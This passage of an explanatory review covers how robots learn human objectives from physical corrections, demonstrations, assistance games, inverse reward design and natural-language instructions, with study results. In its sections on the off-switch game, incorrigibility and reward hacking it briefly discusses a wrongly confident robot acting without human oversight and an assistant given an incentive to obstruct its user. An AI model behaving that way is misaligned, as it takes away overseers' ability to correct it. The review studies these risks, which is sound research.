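When it learns from both sets of demonstrations, it uses a separate β for each feature. It gives laptop distance a low β in the original demonstrations, and in the new ones it gives laptop distance a high β and the other features a low β.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, and could request up to five more. It generally recovered the right objective faster than a robot that asked about features at random. The exception was height above the table, because demonstrations that ignored it were already fairly good and left little to recover.

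Merker and colleagues then compared three kinds of request in a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about.

| Request | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Shows its behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
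| Names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The reward was significantly better when the robot named the feature, but the difference of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range between the best and worst trajectories. The differences in workload and preference weren't significant.

Most of the gain depended on the separate values of β. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used them, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues reply that a robot can assume someone attended to a feature only if it asked them to. People did change what they demonstrated after an explanation, and those who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

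The study didn't test the original problem, which is also the hardest case, of whether the robot can distinguish inattention from real indifference, because the researchers told participants to care about all four features and the robot always named the right one.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

The rules for learning from pushes treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) has the robot consider several connected corrections together. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) looks at what happened before the person stepped in. For example, someone who watches an arm for six seconds and then stops it has probably seen its behaviour get worse.

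The researchers turn each correction into many small comparisons. After the intervention, each moment of the corrected movement counts as better than the matching moment of the robot's plan. Before the intervention, each moment counts as better than the one after it, on the assumption that the person's opinion of the robot fell steadily until they acted. The researchers also tried a version in which that opinion rises to a peak before it falls. A neural network then learns a score that fits the comparisons.

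The data came from 120 people who supervised an arm that picked up and placed objects, and included 876 corrections. The researchers used the scores for two tasks: working out where the person wanted the object to go, and predicting how soon they would intervene. These are the results from the runs used to choose between versions, where lower is better:

| Comparisons used | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
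|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Correction against plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot was most useful for inferring the goal, while the timing of their corrections was most useful for predicting the intervention. A model that combined the best version of each did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training.

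Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the scores to control a robot. Every recording in the prediction test ended in a correction, so the model only had to predict when the correction would come. A robot at work would first have to predict whether anyone would intervene.

The timing of a correction is also useful only if people intervene for good reasons. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the common assumptions that people correct a robot only when its objective is significantly wrong and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is needed. A person may stop a robot out of nervousness when it was about to succeed, or patiently let it continue until it fails.

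### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge also change. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by letting the person rearrange the scene. The robot replays the same movement, and the person moves the laptop until that movement is acceptable. In the cup example, the distance from the laptop would rise by 0.3 and the height wouldn't change.

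A person can also use edits to express wishes about objects that the robot isn't touching, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. The system works in extended reality, with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so users don't risk spilling coffee on a real computer. A user can switch a cup from full to empty to show that its contents matter.

Ngui and colleagues tested three cases. In the first, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop with nothing beside it, and traces made by moving the robot were enough. In the second, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, and none of the models could learn from such traces that only the laptop mattered. Given traces in which the laptop moved away from the cup, a model that used hand-written relations between the gripper and each object learned roughly the right area to avoid. Models that worked out the relations themselves avoided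 too wide an area, but they did better in the third case, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and plan a user study. Ordinary people may produce messier edits. Outside a dedicated teaching session, a robot would have to work out whether someone who moves a laptop is correcting the robot or just wants to use the laptop.

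### Who can push a robot

Unlike most other ways of teaching a robot, pushing lets a person correct a mistake while it is happening and takes little training. None of the participants in the early studies had used the robot arm before, and they needed only a short practice task. But they were mostly young people with technical backgrounds, and pushing an arm may be much harder for a frail person who needs a robot's help at home.

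The method suits a slow robot arm within reach of the person it serves. A passenger can't push a moving car into a wider gap. Someone in the driver's seat can take the wheel, but that could be dangerous in the middle of a merge. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't take the wheel and could only tell the car what they want.

Even a car that could register such corrections would need a different learning rule, because timing is a large part of what the passenger and the other drivers care about in a merge. Bending a trajectory changes where the robot goes but not when, and Losey and colleagues say that preferences about timing would require another way to infer what the person intended.

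Bystanders have even less opportunity to correct a robot. A driver who has to brake for a merging car can't touch it, and the wheelchair user who found a delivery robot on the kerb ramp was stuck in the road with traffic coming. A robot that learned from strangers' pushes would also need to decide which ones to trust, since a prankster can shove it off a ramp as easily as someone who needs to get past.

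## Robots that stay unsure of their objective

A robot that learns from pushes usually plans its next movement as if its latest weights were correct. It could instead account for how uncertain those weights are. Suppose a household robot is 80% sure that its owner wants to get rid of a pile of old letters. If it acts on its best guess, there is a 20% chance that it destroys letters the owner wanted to keep. If its plan allows for the uncertainty, it asks first or leaves the letters alone.

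### One reward, two players

The cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which human and robot share a reward that only the human knows, describes this kind of help. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it belongs to a wider family called assistance games. The game has these parts:

- the states the world can be in, such as what is on the kitchen counter
- the actions open to the human and those open to the robot
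- the probability of each next state, given the present state and what both players do
- θ, a description of what the human wants, which only the human sees
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount for the state s and their actions a_H and a_R
- the starting probabilities of each state and each θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

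Both players try to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the subscripts number the steps. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning. The robot gains by finding out what the human wants because its reward depends on what the human wants, and the human gains by making this clear because a well-informed robot is more useful.

An earlier model by Fern and others treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings, so it couldn't represent a person who changes their behavior to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

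### Giving up a little to teach

Their office-supplies example shows why teaching can be worth what the human gives up to do it. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
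|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot could then infer only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate would be 0.25 and it would make 90 staples. By making one of each instead, the human loses 0.02 but gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the balanced choice is worth 51. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

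Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a human steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in both conditions. In the first, the human collected as much reward as possible, which usually meant going to the best spot and staying there. In the second, the human chose a route that would also inform the robot, such as one that visited two good spots. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true objective. When the reward function had three features, regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2 when the human chose the informative route. With ten features, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3.

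The simulated teacher could calculate what the robot would infer from each route, which a real person can only guess.

### Robots that expect a lesson

A robot can learn more from people who are teaching it if it interprets their actions as lessons. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out a solution to the game in which a pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they convey, and a pragmatic robot interprets them on that assumption.

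In a test in a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. She can't or won't name the recipe. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from her waiting, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps her make soup.

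With four possible recipes, the advantage depended on how reliably the human chose the better action (β in the formula for noisily rational choice).

| The human's reliability | Success with standard inference | Success with a pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

These simulated humans behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. Milli and Dragan found that, with routes from real people, a robot that took behaviour at face value did slightly better even when people were trying to teach. They suggest that making robots easier to teach may be better than having them assume more about their teachers.

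Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They show that a standard robot can become impossible to correct. In one example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

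Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do that, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, so the robot raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and finishes the wrong structure. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have finished the tall shape from the side. No move gets her the wide shape if the robot starts by giving it a probability below one third.

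When a person places a block at the side, a pragmatic robot infers that they want the wide shape, because someone teaching it to build the tall one would have started with the top. But this inference fails with people who are just building rather than teaching. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the success rates are as follows.

| The robot | People who teach | People who just build |
|---|---|---|
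| takes the move at face value | 80% | 80% |
| interprets the move as a lesson | 100% | 60% |

Both sides of the dispute can find support in this table. The pragmatic robot does worse with people who don't know the convention, as Milli and Dragan's proof predicts. But anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from it, while people who want the wide shape can never get it from the face-value robot. Which matters more probably depends on whether people will use the robot often enough to learn how it interprets them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's result covers only tasks where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They tested it by calculation, without human participants.

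Conventions can also fail when the person and the robot interpret them differently. Fisac and colleagues note that a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either works as long as both players agree. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that a person could convey any reward function by using steps through a maze as a code. If the robot decoded the steps wrongly, there would be no limit to how badly it could behave. Ordinary demonstrations convey less, but a small mistake in one usually does only a little harm.

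### A written reward as evidence

Because engineers usually tune a written reward on a few test situations, it is informative about what they want in those situations and may mean nothing elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this into a rule for inference. The probability that a designer writes the reward w̃ when they really want w* is proportional to

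exp(β × the value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test situations).

A higher β means a more competent designer. The robot applies the formula in reverse to find which true rewards could have led the designer to write the reward it was given.

Suppose an engineer tunes a car's reward formula on motorways without pedestrians, and the formula doesn't mention them. The car then meets a pedestrian in a town. Passing at full speed would save time worth 2 points compared with slowing down. The car can detect that it is passing a pedestrian fast, but the formula gives no weight for this, so the car has to consider several possible weights.

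| Possible true weight on passing a pedestrian fast | Driving on the test motorways | Score for passing fast | Score for slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | the same | 12 | 0 |
| 0 (as written) | the same | 2 | 0 |
| −10 | the same | −8 | 0 |

All three weights produce the same driving on the motorways, so the tests give no reason to prefer one over another. Even with this uncertainty, a car that maximised its average score would pass fast, because passing fast averages 2 and slowing down scores 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the plan whose worst possible score is highest. The worst score is −8 for passing fast and 0 for slowing down, so the car slows down.

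"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on simulated grids. The designer's reward covered a target, dirt paths and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often walked into the lava, while a robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The second robot did so even when it had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design had to work from the labels instead of the raw numbers, which made it harder to infer how uncertain the reward was.

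A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk around an unfamiliar pot of gold. What it does also depends on which behaviour scores zero. If staying put scores zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If average behaviour in the test situations scores zero, the robot tries to behave as it did there. The second choice worked best in the grids, perhaps because the new maps were so similar to the old ones.

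### A separate reward for each situation

Engineers usually want one reward function that works in every test situation, but fixing the robot's behaviour in one situation often spoils it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each situation. The robot treats each of these rewards as evidence about a single true reward and combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities.

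Suppose a robot arm has to move past a vase in two kitchens. In one, any weight between 2 and 6 on distance from the vase produces a good path, and in the other, any weight between 4 and 10 does. A designer who works on the kitchens separately might pick 3 and 8. Neither number works in both kitchens, but the robot can infer that the true weight is probably between 4 and 6.

Thirty people recruited online tried both methods on five grid maps, using sliders to set the weights. Sixty others did the same for a simulated arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret in new situations. In the grid study, the average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

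Part of this advantage could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This lowered the regret, but it was still significantly higher than with separate rewards.

Three follow-up studies with 80 people each found smaller benefits, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the task was easy with or without the method, and with all five, writing a reward for each map was as hard as writing one reward for all the maps. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

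Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should follow. Real designers have to choose the path themselves, and they might want incompatible things in different kitchens without noticing.

### What a question is worth

Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is to ask. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −50 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Now suppose the robot asks first and acts only on a yes. It gains 10 in the good case and nothing in the bad case, and asking loses 1 in both, so the average is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

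The value of asking depends on the robot's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the plan is good, asking is worth 10p − 1 and acting at once is worth 10p − 50(1 − p). Asking is the best choice when p is between 10% and 98%. Below 10%, the plan is too unlikely to be good for the question to be worthwhile, and above 98%, the robot should act without asking.

People sometimes give wrong answers. If the owner does so a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 8(1 − e) − 10e − 1 = 7 − 18e. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is still worth 5.2, and it beats doing nothing as long as fewer than about 39% of the answers are wrong.

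The same reasoning applies to a robot with an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the researchers who devised the cooperative game, gives a robot three choices: act without human oversight, shut itself down, or let the human decide. It shows that the robot has an incentive to let the human decide if the human is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of shutting down at zero and assumes that only the human knows the value of acting, as in the example above.

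A robot that is wrongly confident loses this incentive. If a design error makes the robot in the example 99% sure that the plan is good, it calculates a value of 9.4 for acting and 8.9 for asking, so it acts, even though the true value of acting is still −2. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises this kind of objection to the cooperative game, because designers may also make mistakes in the robot's model of the reward.

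### When the right objective is missing

Uncertainty helps only if the true objective is among the possibilities the robot considers. Suppose the robot gives the true objective a probability of 1%, and each answer is four times as likely under that objective as under the others. After four answers, the probability is 72%. But if the probability starts at zero, no number of answers will raise it.

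Missing features are a common reason for this. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a social network that can measure how much people use it but not how much they regret using it. Inverse reward design has the same weakness. A car that can't measure its distance from pedestrians can't include a weight on that distance in its possible objectives, although unfamiliar sensor readings may still make it cautious.

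*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines how such a robot responds to orders. If the robot is missing features, it obeys less often than it should, because it can't represent the reason for an order and may treat the order as a mistake. Irrelevant features make it obey more often, so the paper recommends erring towards too many features. It also proposes a test for missing features. A robot that estimates the most likely objective from a person's orders should nearly always obey the first one. If it finds a reason not to, it is probably missing a feature and should defer to the person. This test resembles the check for pushes that no known feature explains.

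*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This defence doesn't involve asking people about the objective. It protects against a broader range of mistakes than training on one written reward, but a designer still has to judge how strong the correlation is.

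### A wrong picture of the robot

People can also write a bad reward because they misunderstand what the robot's actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) call this expectation mismatch in *Expectation Alignment*. By their definition, a reward satisfies the person who wrote it if every plan that person thinks it will produce would meet their expectations. The reward is misspecified if some plan that is actually best for the robot under that reward would fail to meet them.

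They proved that sometimes no reward passes both tests. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor is mistaken about which is which. A reward that favours the switch she thinks is safe sends the robot to the unsafe state. A reward that favours the other switch would work, but she would reject it. Inferring her "true" reward from the one she wrote doesn't help, because she wrote what she meant.

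The example works because the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the robot would find the right switch whatever she believed about the wiring. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a confused user can write a good reward. It gives designers a reason to let users specify outcomes where possible, and to check what those users believe about the robot.

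Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot work out which states the person might have meant it to reach or avoid. When it can't satisfy all of these possibilities, it asks about particular states ("do I need to avoid this?"). On small simulated grids, the method needed roughly 1 to 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A modified version of inverse reward design usually broke at least one of the person's expectations per task.

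That comparison favours the new method, because the other method could not ask questions and the researchers had replaced its original inference with a shortcut. The new method also has to be given the person's mistaken beliefs in advance. A real robot would first have to discover them, which may be the harder problem.

### Too much to compute

For a long time, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan for every objective the person might have and for everything it might learn later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that both players can act optimally without remembering the whole history. The robot needs only the current state and its probabilities for θ, and the human needs those and θ itself. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than a general cooperative game with hidden information, but it is still very hard.

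In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found an approximate solution to a much larger game. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

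A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because an untrained assistant usually places blocks wrongly. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warned that it could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building. In their own method, a neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and a separate search algorithm uses those predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

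In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built 3%. In a study with real people, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. With the new assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after someone removed one or two.

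The choice of human model also mattered. A simulated human trained to be noisily rational finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A simulated human that only imitated recordings of people was too slow. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants with a human model that combined imitation with planning, using 18 recorded sessions from five people.

Other researchers have found easier special cases. When every goal has its own free signal, planning with Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method takes about as long as it would if the robot already knew the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a repeated game in which the person's preferences change, and proves that the person and the assistant learn near-optimal strategies.

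These results answer much of the objection about computation, at least for games and simulations. They are weaker evidence about cars, where a mistake can do far more harm than one wrong block and the other people on the road aren't trying to help.

### No time to ask

A household robot can wait for an answer, but a car at 100 km/h covers about 110 metres in the four seconds its passenger takes to understand a question and reply. By then, the gap in the next lane may have closed. In the example above, asking is worth 8 minus any loss it causes, so it becomes worse than doing nothing once that loss exceeds 8. Doing nothing isn't safe in fast traffic either. An unsure car may cause a crash if it stops on a motorway, and it may do the wrong thing in a new situation if it carries on as it did in testing.

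The car can ask some questions earlier. If a passenger says before the trip whether tight merges are acceptable, and the answer applies to 20 merges, a question with a penalty of 1 adds only 0.05 to the penalty for each merge. Engineers can ask even earlier, by searching simulated roads for places where plausible rewards lead to different actions and settling those cases before the car goes out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues expected that asking designers such follow-up questions would be key to dealing with wrong objectives. Neither approach helps in a situation nobody thought to ask about.

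A car that has already stopped can also ask remote staff, but their answer may be wrong, as it was for the Waymo car waiting behind a school bus in Austin.

### One reward for many people

The cooperative game has one human with one reward. In the merge where the passenger gains 3 and the driver behind loses 4, the car could ask its passenger whether to merge, and the passenger would probably say yes. The answer would be honest, and the car would have learned the passenger's objective correctly, but the driver behind would still have to brake.

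Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the game to groups of people with competing objectives. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that θ could stand for a welfare function, a rule for combining everyone's interests. But he acknowledged that it might then be unreasonable to assume the human knows θ from the start. The passenger knows how much arriving quickly matters to them, but not how much a stranger minds braking or how to weigh the two.

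A single person may not know their own θ either. Someone who has never tried tea or coffee can't tell a robot which to make, and their first choice reveals little. Hadfield-Menell described later work, led by Lawrence Chan, in which the person finds out what they like over time and the robot learns from the choices they settle on.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to make a more fundamental objection. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, then the true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist. The paper credits these games with representing uncertainty explicitly, but that uncertainty is about which utility function a person has, not whether they have one.

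Even if Berlin was right, a robot can still ask useful questions. Someone who has no exact exchange rate between their own time and a stranger's comfort can still say that a particular merge is too aggressive. But the robot shouldn't assume that enough of these answers will add up to a single formula. If it calculates probabilities on that assumption, it may become overconfident.

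## Giving robots instructions in ordinary language

A planner needs features and weights, so for a long time it could do little with a remark such as "that merge was too aggressive". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because "they are in English".

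Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of human writing, have largely removed that obstacle. Vision-language models also take in images, so they can connect words with what a robot's cameras show. Because people often write about ordinary precautions, these models can supply norms that a designer never wrote down. Sermanet and colleagues note, for example, that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove and that a person with a nut allergy shouldn't get peanuts.

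Engineers use language models to turn a person's words into new weights, to change which features a robot considers, and to check the robot's plans against written principles.

### Three readings of "drive more gently"

Suppose a car normally drives at 50 km/h, brakes at 4 m/s² and stays 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. A passenger who asks it to drive more gently could mean that it should go slower, brake more softly or leave a wider gap. Any of these might satisfy the passenger, but they affect people outside the car differently.

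| Reading | New behaviour | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | 40 km/h | Pedestrians, because the braking distance falls by 36% | Drivers stuck behind, who need 90 seconds longer for 5 km |
| Softer braking | 2 m/s² | The driver behind, who has more time to react | A pedestrian who steps out, because the car needs 48 metres to stop instead of 24 |
| Wider gaps | 3 seconds | The driver in front, who has nobody close behind | Other traffic, because a lane of such cars carries 1,200 an hour instead of 2,400 |

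Softer braking is the most dangerous interpretation of the passenger's request if the planner treats it as a fixed limit. A pedestrian who stepped out 30 metres ahead would be safe with normal braking, but a car limited to softer braking would still be travelling at about 31 km/h when it reached them. The designer would have to restrict softer braking to routine stops, as the passenger probably assumed anyway.

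The meaning of a passenger's request depends on what the car has just done. If the car has just stopped sharply at a traffic light, the request is probably about braking. A language model that receives only the words lacks this context, so it helps to include a record of the last few seconds of driving.

### From words to weights

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine what a driver says with what the driver does at the wheel. Suppose a car passes too close to a traffic cone, and the driver steers away and says "Stay away from cones." The system then goes through four steps:

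1. It measures how much the steering changed each feature, as a robot arm does when it learns from a push.
2. A language model reads the remark together with those changes, the current weights and a description of the scene, and marks the features that the remark is about.
3. In a second request, a language model proposes a change in each marked feature's weight and gives its confidence in that change.
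4. The system combines the steering and the words into new weights.

For each feature, the rule in the fourth step is

w_new = w_old + (σ²Δ + μ) / (σ²/s + 1),

where Δ is the change that the steering caused and μ is the change in weight that the language model proposed. The number σ² is close to 0 when the model is confident and large when it isn't. The number s sets how freely a weight can move, and is much larger for marked features than for the rest. With a confident model the weight changes by about μ, so the words decide. With an unsure one it changes by about sΔ, so the steering decides.

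In this example with made-up numbers, the driver steers the car 0.3 farther from a cone and, by accident, 0.2 farther from a puddle.

The table shows how much the wording matters.

| The driver says | Weight on distance from cones | Weight on distance from puddles |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| "Stay away!" | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| "Stay away from cones" | +0.75 | about 0 |

For "Stay away!", the model marks both features and proposes a cautious 0.3 for each (σ² = 1, s = 1), which leaves the car about as uncertain as if the person had said nothing. For the specific remark, it proposes 0.8 for cones with high confidence (σ² = 0.1) and leaves puddles unmarked, so the accidental change has little effect.

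Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method with simulated drivers. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 after four corrections, compared with 0.59 for learning from steering alone. When the language model marked the relevant features but proposed no changes, the error was 0.30. A version that left the steering out of the fourth step did about as well as the full method, but the simulated remarks matched the car's features closely.

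Real people's instructions were less tidy. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and a microphone, and they often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no single feature. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. In this study, the full method learned significantly better weights than methods that used only words (p = 0.015) or only steering (p = 0.04). Participants also found it easier to understand than the steering-only method, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

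Like the first study of learning from pushes, this one tested only whether people could convey behaviour that the researchers had shown them. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds. The driver's steering takes effect immediately, though, so the delay mainly affects what the car does next.

A passenger who asked this car to drive more gently might not get softer braking. Its features are speed, lane position, the risk of leaving the road, and distance to cones, puddles and other cars. With no feature for braking, the language model could only adjust something else, such as speed.

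### From words to features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes a system called FLEX that lets people change the features themselves. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee over a laptop and its owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then makes up to three edits, in this order:

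1. It checks whether an existing feature covers the remark. If none does, it names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. It infers a broader intention, such as protecting electronics, and rewrites the feature so that it also covers a phone.
3. It goes through the features one at a time and removes any that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

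The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. A person may now be able to add a missing feature with one sentence instead of guiding the arm through a series of traces.

The researchers tested FLEX on small grid maps with seven combinations of these mistakes, including the three below. A score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 the worst.

| Method | A feature is missing | A feature is too narrow | All three edits needed |
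|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

All four methods used the same language model, GPT-4o, so the difference in their results seems to come from breaking the request into steps. GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might do better when asked for everything at once.

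Twelve people then typed corrections over five rounds, with the researchers changing the objects on the table between rounds. The participants rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the method that only added features and the one that only removed them. They watched a simulated arm because some rival methods produced erratic movements. The researchers later combined the same corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the intended objective by the end of the sequence.

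FLEX doesn't account for how much a feature matters. If the owner says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" and the list of features already covers laptops, the system doesn't use the request for more distance. QuickLAP can use that kind of remark but can't add a feature, so the two methods complement each other.

The broader intention is also a guess based on common sense, and the researchers acknowledge that it fails for personal or unusual preferences. For example, an owner may care about the laptop only because it stands on a wobbly table. Removing features has a different risk: a feature that seems irrelevant to the owner's remark may protect someone else. A designer would probably want to exempt features such as distance from a child from removal.

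### Speaking through an intermediary

What people tell a robot may also depend on whether a person or a machine relays the message. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm that was packing a box. In one condition, they talked to a human expert who steered the arm by remote control. In the other, they gave one spoken instruction to a voice agent, which turned the instruction into a position for the object. The agent recognised a fixed set of keywords and did not use a large language model.

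Each person did three tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and putting related objects together. The robot first placed an object without guidance, and the person corrected it. The researchers then rearranged the other objects to see whether the robot could apply the correction to the new layout.

People used significantly fewer words with the voice agent in the protection and grouping tasks. The corrected packing was equivalent in quality under the two conditions for tightness and grouping, but the study couldn't establish equivalence for protection. Longer instructions weren't significantly associated with better packing.

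After the rearrangement, grouping got significantly worse with the voice agent but not with the expert. Kotapati and colleagues suggest that the robot had stored "group it with Object 2" as a fixed direction and distance, which doesn't capture the idea of belonging together. If the robot places an object 4 cm to the right of its partner and the unrelated object is 12 cm away, the study's formula gives a score of 1 − 4/(4 + 12) = 0.75. If the unrelated object is then moved to 4 cm away on the other side, the score falls to 0.5, although the object is as close to its partner as before.

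This explanation is incomplete, because the robot stored the expert's corrections in the same form. Perhaps the expert chose positions that happened to suit the new layout better, but 12 people and one expert are too few to tell.

Eight participants found both intermediaries equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three chose the voice agent, and four saw no difference. People who used the voice agent had a card listing the permitted phrases, which probably accounts for much of the difference in length. An agent with a modern language model could accept freer speech and ask what the person meant, so these results don't show how people would talk to one.

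### Checking a plan against written principles

Changing weights and features gives the speaker more influence over the robot. Bystanders usually have no such influence, and the speaker may want something harmful. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore give the model a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that it reads before judging an instruction.

They generate these rules from examples:

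1. They take a photograph of a real home or office.
2. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it.
3. The vision-language model invents a job for the robot and writes instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. The researchers assemble the rules into a constitution.

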